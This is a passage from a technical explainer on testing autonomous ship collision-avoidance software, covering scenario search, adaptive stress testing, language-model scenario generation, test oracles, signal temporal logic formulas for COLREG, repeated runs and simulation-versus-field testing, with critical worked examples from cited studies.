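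They then described each hazardous encounter by six numbers. Three measured how near and how imminent a collision was with each of the other vessels and with the shore. The others were the share of the cargo ship's possible speeds and courses that would lead to a collision, the change in velocity it needed to escape, and the severity of the weather. They used a clustering algorithm to group encounters with similar values into 62 clusters, and kept the encounter with the highest average score from each.

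The calculation took 16 minutes on a desktop computer and didn't involve any collision-avoidance software, so testers can use the same 62 scenarios for competing products. But the risk scores don't reflect any particular product's weaknesses. Bolbot and colleagues assume that a system which passes the riskiest encounter in a group will pass the others too. A system whose camera can't detect a white sail against low sun may fail a low-scoring encounter and pass a high-scoring one. Testers can check the assumption by also running a few of the discarded encounters, for example five from each group, or 310 in all.

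The weather score multiplies wave height, current and wind speed, so an encounter with high waves and strong wind but no current gets the same score as a flat calm. Bolbot and colleagues acknowledge that the "safe" encounters they discarded could have revealed software that swerves unnecessarily, but they leave this problem out of their study. The number of groups had not settled either, with 43 for 1,000 samples, 97 for 5,000 and 62 for 10,000.

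### The search loop

Search needs a criticality measure, a number that shows how close a run came to harm. For the ferry, let f(x) be the smallest distance between ferry and kayak in concrete scenario x, and let any distance below d count as a failure. The search then runs as follows:

1. Sample a first batch of scenarios, simulate them and record f(x) for each.
2. Propose new scenarios in places where the record suggests that f(x) will be low.
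3. Simulate the proposed scenarios.
4. Score each run by calculating f(x), and save every scenario in which f(x) < d.
5. Update the record, along with any model that guides the proposals.
6. Return to step 2 until the simulation budget runs out.

The measure has to be graded, because a pass or fail result can't guide the search until it finds its first failure. A drop in distance from 400 to 150 metres, by contrast, shows that a change made the scenario more dangerous. Testers can also use the margin by which a ship kept or broke a rule written in temporal logic.

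Some failures give no such warning. For example, the ferry software stops tracking a kayak after five seconds out of view. The ferry keeps the same distance from the kayak whether the workboat hides it for one second or 4.9, but fails when it is hidden for more than five. A search guided by distance would find this failure no faster than random sampling, but a hazard analysis could find it on paper.

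### Ways of proposing the next scenario

Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, picks those with the most dangerous scores as parents, combines their values and makes small random changes. For example, a child might take its crossing angle from one parent and its visibility from the other, with the kayak moving slightly faster than in either. The method handles many kinds of parameters but may need thousands of simulations. Khatiri and colleagues used it in 2025 on an industrial robot's navigation system, and Hodge and colleagues report that it exposed failures that manual and random testing often missed.

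Bayesian optimisation suits simulators that are too slow to run many times. It fits a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the score of an untested scenario and how uncertain that prediction is. A formula combines both to choose the next scenario to simulate, and the result updates the model.

Suppose a scenario fails when the distance drops below 100 metres. The model predicts 300 metres for one scenario, with a standard deviation of 20, and 400 metres for another, with a standard deviation of 200. The search should run the second because, despite its larger predicted distance, it has about a 7 percent chance of failing if the errors follow a normal distribution, while the first has practically none. Karunakaran and colleagues point out that the method can handle only a limited number of parameters. Torben and colleagues applied this kind of model to ship collision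 avoidance in 2022. Bolbot and colleagues object that the approach still needs a significant number of simulations.

In an early maritime example, *Scenario-based Testing of a Ship Collision Avoidance System*, Porres, Azimi and Lilius (2020) used a neural network to choose the scenarios. They trained it during the tests to recognise scenarios likely to end in a near miss or a breach of COLREG, using each simulation result as a new training example. This avoided the separate round of simulations otherwise needed to train a surrogate model before the search begins.

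The tested system was itself a neural network that had learned collision avoidance by trial and error. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method generated 6,000 scenarios, most of them challenging, but doesn't give a percentage. The work mattered mainly because most navigation algorithms at the time were tested so little. Porres and colleagues reviewed 132 papers on ship navigation algorithms and found that 86 relied on simulations of between 1 and 12 scenarios, three used a real or model boat, and the rest reported no verification or validation.

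### Looking for the likeliest failure

A search that only minimises distance may return an unlikely scenario, such as a speedboat that zigzags at full throttle until it hits the ferry. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Ritchie Lee and colleagues used it to test a prototype airborne collision avoidance system, finding the most likely flight paths that lead to a mid-air collision.

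At each step t, the search chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust, a sensor error or another vessel's turn. A model supplied by the testers gives the probability P(xₜ | sₜ) of this disturbance in the current state sₜ. The search tries to maximise

P(x₀ | s₀) × P(x₁ | s₁) × … × P(x_T | s_T),

provided that the run ends in failure. Imagine two ways to cause a collision. One takes three fairly unusual turns with a probability of 0.1 each, for a product of 0.001. The other takes two ordinary movements with a probability of 0.9 each and one wild swerve with a probability of 0.0001, for a product of 0.000081. The search should prefer the three fairly unusual turns, which are about twelve times as likely.

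Developers often use reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure, training a software agent to choose the disturbances. At each step, the agent receives a reward of log P(xₜ | sₜ), the log-probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ, so unlikely disturbances reduce its total reward more. A run that ends without a failure brings a further penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failure, which helps the agent learn from those runs too. The result is only as realistic as the probabilities. If the testers' model makes sharp turns too likely, the failure that the search identifies as most likely will contain too many of them.

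### A ship stress test from November 2026

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated ship. The simulation joined separate models of the hull, rudder, engine and control software that exchanged only inputs and outputs, so manufacturers can supply such models without revealing how they work. Because the testing agent had no access to the ship's full state, its neural network had a memory of earlier observations.

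The agent controlled two other vessels and tried to make them collide with the ship. An earlier version of the method controlled only one vessel and found near misses but no collisions. Each vessel started on a straight route, and the agent could add up to five waypoints, each turning the route by no more than 30 degrees. Each waypoint had to bring the vessel closer to its destination, so the vessel could not circle back to chase the ship.

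The tested collision-avoidance software was deliberately simple. It slowed the ship and turned it to starboard by a fixed angle, and it responded only to the most threatening vessel at any time. Sitorus and colleagues trained the agent on 100 traffic situations from DNV's scenario generator, then counted how many the agent could turn into collisions. They also changed the software to turn the ship to port instead.

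| Tested software | Training of the agent | Collisions in 100 situations |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to starboard | 10 million steps | 68 |
| Turns to starboard | 4 million further steps | 70 |
| Turns to port | 10 million steps against the starboard version only | 19 |
| Turns to port | 10 million further steps against both versions | 55 |

After further training, the agent caused collisions in 55 situations with either version, so much of the drop to 19 came from the agent's unfamiliarity with the new software. Without that training, a tester could easily have concluded that turning to port was much safer. Testers who compare two versions need to retrain the search for each, and one training run took five days or more on 64 processor cores.

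The evidence that memory helped is weak. Over five training runs, agents with memory caused collisions in 66.8 percent of situations on average, compared with 65.2 percent for otherwise identical agents without it. The results without memory ranged from 58 to 71 percent, so a difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. A different learning algorithm, also without memory, averaged 51.8 percent.

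The 68 collisions show that the agent could exploit the software's inability to handle more than one threat at a time, a weakness its developers already knew about. They don't show that it would find an unknown weakness in a commercial product. The agent was also tested only in situations it had trained on, not in new traffic. Its results weren't compared with those of vessels that keep straight on or turn at random, which might have caused some of the same collisions.

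The collisions aren't necessarily the most likely ones either. Sitorus and colleagues rewarded the agent for smooth routes, but also for steering towards an interception, regardless of how often real crews do so. The two vessels had no collision-avoidance software of their own, so the test shows what the ship does when others steer smoothly into its path and never give way.

### Language models that write scenarios

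Hodge and colleagues replaced the mathematical search with two language models running on a laptop. They tested a simulated robot in a circular room. It had to visit numbered tiles along the wall in ascending order without hitting obstacles. It was trained by reinforcement learning to navigate using seven laser beams, none of which pointed backwards.

One model, Qwen3-Coder, received descriptions of the room, the robot, the requirements and the task. It wrote four scenarios at a time, giving the position and size of every obstacle, the number and position of every tile, and a written description. A second model, Nemotron 3, criticised each scenario, and Qwen revised it. Hodge and colleagues used a separate critic because Qwen tended to confirm its own work. An ordinary program then checked the format before the simulation began.

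The robot attempted each scenario 50 times. If it succeeded in 45 attempts or fewer, had more than 24 collisions or visited less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the system requested similar scenarios. Otherwise, the system requested scenarios different from recent ones.

The researchers compared 512 of the scenarios written by language models with two sets of 512 random ones, running 25,600 attempts for each set. Scenarios in all three sets could have 1 to 20 tiles. The robot completed its task in 82.0 percent of attempts in the random set with 1 to 10 movable obstacles per scenario, and in 79.6 percent in the random set with 5 to 10. It succeeded less often, and had more collisions, in the scenarios written by language models.

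This doesn't establish that the models were good at placing obstacles. They usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the highest numbers allowed, and some of their scenarios broke the rules by exceeding the obstacle limit. More tiles alone make failure more likely. Suppose the robot has a 2 percent chance of failing the task at each tile. It would then complete 67 percent of tasks with 20 tiles, compared with 81 percent if task length varied evenly from 1 to 20 tiles, which is about its success rate in the random sets. A simple instruction to use 20 tiles could therefore have lowered the success rate by 14 points.

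The gain from clever placement is therefore unproven and may be small. Testing a third random set with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles in every scenario would have measured it directly.

The number of tiles may also explain why the robot generally earned higher rewards in the language models' scenarios even though it failed more often, a result that puzzled Hodge and colleagues. The robot received one point for each correct tile, so a typical 20-tile scenario offered about twice as many points as a random one.

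Success rate is a poor measure of safety here because an attempt continued after a collision. In the scenario with the second-lowest reward, the robot hit obstacles 144 times in 50 attempts but still completed 43 of them. The safety requirement was zero collisions, so comparing collisions per tile visited would be more informative than comparing success rates.

The written descriptions are the most useful part of the method because they make patterns easier to notice than a list of coordinates would. For example, the two scenarios with the lowest rewards both had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which suggests a triggering condition that engineers can examine and add to the robot's training.

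### How search goes wrong

One of those two scenarios is a revised version of the other, which illustrates a common problem. Once a search has found a scenario that causes a failure, slightly changed versions of it usually cause failures too, so 300 failures may all come from one defect. Testers should group failures by what went wrong and count the groups. They can also set the search to give lower scores to scenarios close to those it has already found, or restart it in parts of the space it hasn't visited.

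Search may also produce situations that no system could handle. Some of the language models' layouts left gaps too narrow for the robot to reach a tile, and Hodge and colleagues observed that the robot couldn't recognise when it was boxed in. The robot can't reach the tile in such a layout, but it can still avoid ramming the obstacles. For ships, testers can check whether any turn or change of speed would have avoided the collision. If none would, the collision shouldn't count as a failure to avoid one, though testers may still be able to use the scenario to check whether the ship reduced the force of the impact.

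Other situations are possible but very unlikely. Sitorus and colleagues criticise earlier stress tests that let the agent change another vessel's acceleration at short, fixed intervals, because the vessel might steer continuously at the tested ship. Limits on turning and waypoints reduce this problem, but limits that are too tight can also rule out the behaviour of a real but careless skipper.

A search will find failures caused by errors in the simulator as readily as those caused by defects in the ship. Suppose the simulator calculates the force on the rudder from the ship's speed alone and ignores the water that the propeller pushes past the rudder. The simulated ship then turns much less at low speed than the real one would. A search for collisions will soon concentrate on slow encounters and produce dozens of failures that the collision-avoidance software didn't cause. Random sampling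 would include some of the same false failures but wouldn't concentrate on them. Testers should therefore repeat a few failures from each group in a different simulator or, where it is safe, on the water.

These checks take human judgement. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes DNV's approach to testing ships, which uses the results of each round to generate further scenarios automatically. Human testers configure and monitor the process, examine the results and check individual cases. When a search returns thousands of runs, testers can inspect only a few, so it helps to group the failures first.

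Even after testers remove duplicates and false failures, the number of failures left isn't a failure rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 searched runs fail, all with a long workboat and poor visibility. If those conditions occur together in one crossing in 5,000, they cause a failure in at most one crossing in 5,000, not in 40 percent. Testers can estimate a rate from such runs only if they know how much more often the search chose each scenario than it would occur in operation, and correct for the difference. Karunakaran and colleagues describe this kind of search as a complement to testing on a finite set of scenarios, because it reveals weaknesses but provides no statistical argument for safety.

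A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The system may be safe, or the search may have got stuck, as the agent trained against the starboard version largely did when run against the port version. Testers can check the search by planting a known defect, such as a 10-degree blind spot, in a copy of the software and running the same search on it. If the search misses the planted defect, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the system is safe.

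Testers can use some of their simulation runs for random draws from the logical scenario and the rest for search. They should report the two sets of results separately. Combining 2 failures in 1,000 random runs with 400 in 1,000 searched runs would give a rate of 20 percent, which is neither the ferry's failure rate under random sampling nor the rate at which the search finds failures.

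## Deciding whether the system passed

Running a concrete scenario produces a log of positions, speeds and commands. Testers then need a test oracle, a rule or procedure that uses the log to decide whether the system passed. For an invoicing program, the oracle can compare the printed total with the correct one. But often nobody knows the right answer in advance, which software engineers call the oracle problem (Mughal, 2026, *LLM-Based Test Oracles*).

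The problem is worse for AI systems in open environments. A ship on a collision course can turn 30 degrees, turn 60 degrees or slow down, and all of these may be correct. *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Frey, Kargén and Varró, 2025) therefore describes the oracle for a COLREG test as a set of acceptable trajectories plus a collision check. But COLREG defines the acceptable trajectories only vaguely, using terms such as "safe speed" and "readily apparent". The same scenario can also end differently each time testers run it, so the verdict from a single run may depend on chance.

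### What to measure

The simplest criterion is a physical limit, such as a minimum separation. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) describes drone-testing competitions in which a test is critical if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

Separation doesn't show how late the system reacted. Two ships may both pass another vessel at 150 metres, although one turned eight minutes before the closest approach and the other 40 seconds before. Testers can tell them apart by calculating the time to closest approach. If r is the other ship's position relative to the tested ship and v is its relative velocity, then

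time to closest approach = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance at that moment is the length of r + v × time. For a ship 2,000 metres ahead and 300 metres to one side, approaching at 10 metres per second parallel to the tested ship's course, the closest approach is 200 seconds away, at 300 metres. The formula assumes that both ships keep their course and speed, so testers recalculate it throughout the run.

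A ship can stay within every physical limit and still break the rules, for instance by turning to port in a head-on encounter. Several research groups score compliance with COLREG. Tengesdal and Johansen built a simulator that calculates penalties for breaches of individual rules (*Simulation Framework and Software Environment for Evaluating Automatic Ship Collision Avoidance Algorithms*). Scores can rank two systems, but an oracle also needs a threshold to decide whether a system passed. Two earlier methods, by Woerner and Hagen, gave scores from 0 to 1 but didn't specify what score was acceptable.

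Testers can also compare the system with competent people. They could put twenty navigators through the same encounters in a bridge simulator and record how early they turned and how far away they passed. If the navigators passed at 400 to 900 metres and the software at 250, testers should explain the difference, but it doesn't prove that the software is unsafe, since software may react faster and need less room. Testers can use a reference system instead of navigators, but they won't notice any mistake that both systems make.

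When no reference exists, testers can check a relation that must hold between two runs, which is called metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) applied it to drones avoiding obstacles. For a ship in calm water, rotating the whole encounter by 90 degrees should rotate the ship's manoeuvre by 90 degrees and change nothing else. Testers can detect a violation of this relation without knowing the right manoeuvre, but a ship that always turns the wrong way would still pass.

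The relation also has to be true. Mirroring an encounter isn't a valid test, because COLREG treats port and starboard differently. Shrinah and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a drone's clearance on a route with a single straight segment, where the network's typical error was 0.50 metres. When they moved the obstacle layouts to three other routes, the error was between 0.71 and 1.46 metres, probably because some of those routes passed the obstacles more than once. Testers who rotate or move an encounter therefore need to do the same to everything that could affect the system, including the route before and after the encounter.

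### Signal temporal logic

Many requirements concern time as well as distance, such as "keep at least 100 metres away throughout the encounter" or "return to the route within 20 minutes". Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a limit, and its operators combine these statements and specify when they must hold.

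An STL formula also has a robustness value, which measures how far the run was from the boundary between pass and fail. The table follows the definitions in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013), with A and B standing for any two formulas.

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| d − 100 ≥ 0 | The distance d is at least 100 metres | d − 100 |
| not A | A is false | The robustness of A with its sign reversed |
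| A and B | Both are true | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | At least one is true | The larger of the two values |
| always A | A is true at every moment in a stated period | The lowest value of A in the period |
| eventually A | A is true at some moment in the period | The highest value of A in the period |
| A until B | B becomes true at some moment in the period, and A is true up to then | For each possible moment, the smaller of B's value then and A's lowest value so far; the highest of these counts |
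| if A then B | A is false or B is true | The larger of B's value and A's value with its sign reversed |

The requirement to keep 100 metres away during a five-minute encounter is

always, from minute 0 to minute 5: d(t) − 100 ≥ 0

and its robustness is the smallest value of d(t) − 100 in those five minutes. The next table applies it to two invented runs.

| Minute | Run 1: distance (m) | Run 1: d − 100 | Run 2: distance (m) | Run 2: d − 100 |
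|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 800 | 900 | 800 |
| 1 | 615 | 515 | 604 | 504 |
| 2 | 345 | 245 | 312 | 212 |
| 3 | 180 | **80** | 90 | **−10** |
| 4 | 345 | 245 | 312 | 212 |
| 5 | 615 | 515 | 604 | 504 |

Run 1 has a robustness of 80 and passes with a margin. Run 2 has a robustness of −10 and fails, even though the ship kept the required distance at five of the six recorded moments.

Donzé and colleagues proved that a positive value always means the run satisfied the formula, and a negative value means it didn't. They also proved that the size of a positive value shows how large an error can be without changing the verdict. Run 1 would still pass if every distance in the log were wrong by less than 80 metres.

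The simulator has to record the distance between the ships often enough, however. If it had taken each record in run 2 half a minute later, the smallest distance in the log would have been 174 metres, and the ship would have passed with a robustness of 74. When ships approach each other at 5 metres per second, the simulator needs to record the distance about once a second.

When a system must meet several requirements at once, its combined robustness is the smallest of the individual values. Suppose the ship in run 1 must also end up within 50 metres of its route, and it gets within 20, for a robustness of 30. The combined robustness is then 30, and a report that gives only that value leaves out the separation margin of 80. If one requirement is in metres and another in degrees, testers must first convert both to a common scale, and the choice of scale determines which requirement appears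 worst.

A system can satisfy an "if … then" formula because the "if" condition never occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) expresses the duty to give way as such a formula. If an encounter persists for a set time, the ship must make the required turn within a second set time and end the risk of collision within twice that time. When no encounter occurs, the ship satisfies the formula without doing anything.

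Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs contain no encounter, and the ship behaves correctly in 60 of the other 100. The pass rate is 96 percent, but the ship handled only 60 percent of the encounters correctly. Müller and colleagues calculated the robustness of the "if" and "then" parts separately, and testers can use the same method to exclude vacuous passes, which are runs that pass only because the "if" part was never met.

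When positions are uncertain, a range represents robustness more accurately than a single value. If each distance could be wrong by 15 metres, run 1's robustness lies between 65 and 95, and run 2's between −25 and 5. Run 1 has passed, but run 2 may have passed or failed. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) calculate such ranges in real time from the set of positions and speeds that another vessel could reach, with a stated probability that the range is correct. They tested the method on model vessels in waves and report that it detected risk better than ordinary STL and a common risk measure. Their formulas detect encounters that require an evasive manoeuvre, but testers would need further formulas to judge the manoeuvre itself.

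### DNV's formulas for COLREG

The most detailed attempt to turn COLREG into pass criteria comes from DNV. *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025) gives STL formulas for eight rules. It extends Torben's work in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, which covered fewer of them.

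Most of the formulas rely on regions drawn around each ship. The basic region depends on how the ship manoeuvres, and it gets longer as the ship's speed increases. A second region, about four times as long, represents the space a ship needs to act "in ample time".

| COLREG rule | What the formula checks |
|---|---|
| 2 (responsibility) | The two ships' basic regions never overlap |
| 6 (safe speed) | Speed stays between a minimum for steering and a maximum that falls with poor visibility, dense traffic or a nearby shore |
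| 8 and 16 (avoiding action, giving way) | The long regions never overlap, the ships pass at a safe distance, and the first change of course or speed is large enough for others to notice |
| 13 and 15 (overtaking, crossing) | The long regions never overlap |
| 14 (head-on) | The ship turns to starboard and the ships pass port side to port side |
| 17 (standing on) | The ship holds its course and speed until the other comes too close |

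Rule 17 was the hardest to formalise because the stand-on ship's duty changes during the encounter. It must first hold its course and speed, later may take avoiding action, and finally must take it. Pedersen and colleagues set the boundaries by the time to closest approach. In their example, the stand-on ship may manoeuvre once the other ship is within seven minutes and must manoeuvre once it is within five, and the other ship should never come within two. A slow ship approaching from behind can be very near and still be seven minutes away, so they added minimum distances. Their formula uses only the outer and inner boundaries, so it doesn't check separately whether the ship manoeuvred when the five-minute limit required it to.

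They tried the formulas in a simulation with three ships. The tested ship headed east and met one ship head-on, which required a turn to starboard. Another crossed from its port side, which required the tested ship to hold its course. Neither of the other ships took avoiding action. In the first run, the tested ship turned to starboard and passed close behind the crossing ship. In the second, it sailed a full circle before turning to starboard. Robustness ran from −1 to 1.

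| Rule | First run, head-on ship | First run, crossing ship | Second run, head-on ship | Second run, crossing ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 0.86 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 15 | – | −0.13 | – | 0.01 |
| 17 | – | −1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The first run failed four rules with respect to the crossing ship, and the second passed every rule. An oracle that checked only the head-on ship would have rated the first run higher. The formulas also show which duty the ship neglected, which a collision check wouldn't, since the ships didn't collide in either run.

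The individual numbers are harder to interpret. In the first run, the same close pass scored −0.02 under rule 2 and −1.00 under rule 17, because the region for rule 17 is larger. So a lower score under one rule than another doesn't show that the breach was more serious. The second run scored only 0.01 under rules 8 and 15, so a slight error in the simulator could turn those passes into fails.

The perfect score under rule 17 is surprising for a ship that sailed a full circle when it was supposed to hold its course. Perhaps the crossing ship was already within the seven-minute boundary, where manoeuvring is allowed. Or the formula may compare the headings before and after the turn, which are the same after a full circle. Testers should look at the track before they accept such a score.

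Two runs of one encounter show that the formulas can distinguish a poor manoeuvre from a better one, but not that the boundaries match what experienced navigators consider safe. Pedersen and colleagues describe their values as suggestions and plan to adjust them using recorded traffic, accident reports and interviews with navigators.

Other researchers have drawn the boundaries differently. Dietrich and colleagues count an encounter as head-on if the other ship's course is within 10 degrees of directly opposite, whereas DNV's scenario templates use 5 degrees by default. If another ship approaches slightly on the port bow with a course 8 degrees from opposite, the tested ship must turn to starboard under the 10-degree limit. But under the 5-degree limit, the tested ship is the stand-on ship in a crossing, and the same turn can count as a breach. Test reports should therefore state the limits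 along with the verdicts.

### From a pass criterion to a sensing requirement

Once testers can score a run, they can also find out how accurate the ship's sensors have to be. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, gave a collision-avoidance system inaccurate positions for another ship. They added normally distributed random errors and raised the standard deviation step by step, with 1,000 simulated runs at each level.

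| | Crossing | Head-on |
|---|---|---|
| Average closest distance without errors | 358 m | 374 m |
| Average closest distance with large errors | about 330 m, from a standard deviation of 8 m | about 365 m, above 15 m |
| Course changes of more than 10 degrees per run, without errors | about 7 | about 3 |

The crossing was more sensitive to sensor error. Errors of 8 metres reduced the average closest distance by about 28 metres, so testers can't estimate the effect by subtracting the sensor error from the safety margin. The errors also led the ship to change course more often, and closest distances varied more from run to run.

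Løvoll and colleagues didn't derive a specific sensing requirement, but doing so is straightforward. Suppose the ship must pass other ships at an average distance of at least 350 metres. In the crossing, it meets this criterion with perfect information but fails when the position error has a standard deviation of 8 metres, so the limit is between 0 and 8 metres. Further runs might put it at 4 metres. The ship can tolerate much larger errors in the head-on encounter, so the requirement would come from the crossing, and the sensing component would have to locate other ships with a standard deviation of no more than 4 metres. Its developers could then test the cameras and radar against vessels whose positions they know, without simulating the rest of the ship.

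An average is a lenient criterion because a few very close passes barely change it. With 1,000 runs per level, testers could instead require 990 of them to stay above 300 metres, which would probably allow less sensor error.

Better sensors can't fix every failure. Under COLREG, vessels should make few, clear manoeuvres, and seven course changes in one crossing would break a strict limit on their number even with perfect information. Løvoll and colleagues attribute the repeated changes to a weakness in the collision-avoidance system they chose.

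The study covered two encounters in calm, open water, using a simple simulator and errors that weren't based on real sensors. Cameras and radar can also lose a ship for half a minute, which a standard deviation doesn't describe. Testers could find a separate limit for such gaps by hiding the other ship for increasingly long periods until the tested ship fails.

### Safe failures and lucky passes

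Any fixed threshold will produce the wrong verdict on some runs. If the minimum distance is 100 metres, a ferry fails when it passes a moored barge at 95 metres, slowly and under full control, but succeeds when it swerves back and forth and happens to pass at 105 metres.

Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, found this pattern in more than 5,000 simulated drone flights. Among four flights past nearly identical obstacles, one stayed outside the 1.5-metre limit but hesitated and changed direction erratically, while another followed a smooth path but came too close. They therefore labelled the safety of flights by hand instead of relying on the limit.

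Erratic steering is a useful warning sign but can't replace the distance limit. Depending on the data set, it preceded 64 to 89 percent of unsafe states, and only 50 to 74 percent of erratic decisions led to one. Testers can use it to choose which passes a person should review.

"Good seamanship" is even harder to express as a formula. Rule 8 mentions it, but DNV's formula for that part of the rule checks only the distance between two regions. A navigator might also consider whether the other crew seems confused, or whether a turn now will cause trouble with a third ship in ten minutes. Engineers can add formulas for individual habits like these, but they can't list every such habit.

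Testers can at least measure how often the oracle disagrees with experts. Experienced navigators could judge a random sample of passes and failures without seeing the oracle's verdicts. If they reject 8 of 100 passes, about 8 percent of the runs the oracle passes should have failed, and testers can use the rejected runs to find which formulas need work.

The oracle itself may contain mistakes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that test runs use the oracle without testing it, so its faults stay hidden. As a remedy, it proposes planting faults. For a ship, testers could edit a log so that the ship turns to port in a head-on encounter or passes at 20 metres, then check that the oracle rejects the edited log.

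### Combining repeated runs

Repeated runs of one scenario can differ because of the system, the simulator or both. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied two examples. In the first, software that assigns lifts to passengers uses a randomised search, while the simulator always behaves the same way. In the second, a small rover steers by camera, and its path varies with the simulator's physics calculations, image-processing times and message delays.

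The verdict depends on what causes a failure. The lift software will make the same kind of random choices in a real building, so its occasional failures are genuine. Some of the rover's failures may come from delays that occur only on the test computer, so its developers need to measure the delays on the actual rover before deciding whether those failures count.

A single run can easily miss an intermittent failure. If a system fails a scenario 10 percent of the time, it has a 90 percent chance of passing one run, a 73 percent chance of passing three in a row and a 4 percent chance of passing thirty. Valle and colleagues use thirty runs by default. *FLYINGTRUST* (2025), a benchmark for drone navigation, uses ten for each combination of algorithm, scenario and drone. Ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

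Testers also need a rule for combining the results. Shrinah and colleagues run each drone test three times and call it critical if the average of the three minimum clearances is below 1.5 metres. This suits their purpose of ranking test generators, but it would be dangerous as a safety criterion. A drone that hits an obstacle in one run and clears it by 2.5 metres in the other two has an average clearance of 1.67 metres, so the test wouldn't count as critical.

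The pass rule for a safety test should treat severe failures separately. For example, a ferry might pass a scenario only if none of 30 runs ends in a collision and at least 29 keep the required distance. Testers should set the rule and the number of runs beforehand. Otherwise, they could repeat a failed scenario until the system passes.

Testers can save simulation time with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough to decide. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts this method to AI agents. Suppose testers want to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 10 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. Each pass is 0.90/0.99 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, and each failure is ten times as likely. The testers multiply these ratios as the runs come in. They can accept the system after 31 passes in a row,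 or reject it if a second failure occurs within the first 19 runs.

Whether to repeat a scenario depends on what testers want to learn. With a budget of 3,000 runs, testers who want the average failure rate across a logical scenario should run 3,000 different random variants once each, because new variants provide more information than repeats. If they want to know whether a software update fixed a particular failure, they should repeat that scenario before and after the update. Valle and colleagues found that cutting a failing lift scenario down to the part that triggers the failure often made the failure occur more consistently, so fewer repeats would be needed.

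## Running scenarios in simulation and in the field

The log that testers judge can come from a simulator, a real vessel or a mixture of the two. A ferry that passes a scenario in software may fail it on the water, where its rudder responds more slowly and spray wets the camera. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the difference between simulated and real runs the reality gap. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the system passes scenarios it would fail in the field. Defects in the simulator can also create false alarms, so engineers lose time on failures that would never happen in the field.

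### The range of test environments

Test environments differ in how much of the system and its surroundings is real. In software-in-the-loop testing, the system's own software controls a simulated vehicle. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects physical parts, such as the on-board computer, to the simulation. In a mixed test, a real vehicle moves while a simulator supplies some or all of what it senses. On a closed site, such as a test lake, the vehicle meets real objects that testers have put there. In live operation, it does its intended job among people who aren't part of the test.

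| Environment | What it can show | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Wrong decisions and coding mistakes, across thousands of variants | Building and checking the models, after which each run is cheap |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays, overloaded computers, faulty connections | A test bench, and runs that usually take as long as the real encounter |
| Mixed test | How the real vehicle manoeuvres when a collision is close | A vehicle, a crew, open space and a link to the simulator |
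| Closed site | Whether real sensors detect real objects, and whether all the parts work together | Staff, dummies and waiting for the right weather, for a small number of runs |
| Live operation | Conditions that nobody thought of staging, and how often each condition occurs | Constant supervision and some risk to outsiders, with few dangerous encounters to learn from |

Simulation is the only one of these that testers can easily scale up. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes a project with a longline fishing vessel in which the control software and the simulated ship both ran in the cloud. This set-up allows many copies of the software to run at once, each with its own simulated ship. On a single hardware bench, 1,000 encounters of twenty minutes each would take about two weeks nonstop. DNV reports savings in time and money but gives no figures.

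The names of the environments don't fully specify which parts of a test are real. Two "mixed" tests may differ in whether the camera images, the other vessels or the wind are real. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore describe each set-up by six components: the surroundings, the other actors, the sensing, the positioning, the vehicle's motion and the control computer. A test report that states which of the six were real is much more informative than one that only names the environment.

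### Which scenario goes where

A workable rule is to run each scenario in the cheapest environment where a failure can't hurt anyone and everything likely to change the verdict is either real or simulated with a validated model. ISO counts the test platform as part of a test case, so testers should record their choice of environment before the run.

For the harbour ferry, the rule might give these assignments:

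- The software deletes a kayak that has been out of view for five seconds. This depends only on the program's memory, so testers can run thousands of variants in software.
- The on-board computer falls behind when thirty boats are in view. This needs the real computer, on a bench.
- A kayak comes out from behind a workboat 60 metres ahead, and the ferry has to stop. If nobody has validated the model of the ferry's braking, this needs the real ferry and a simulated kayak.
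- The detector misses a wet kayak against low sun. This needs a real camera, a real kayak and real sun, on a closed site.
- Nobody knows how often kayaks cross the route. Only live operation can answer this, and a human crew can steer while the software merely records what it would have done.

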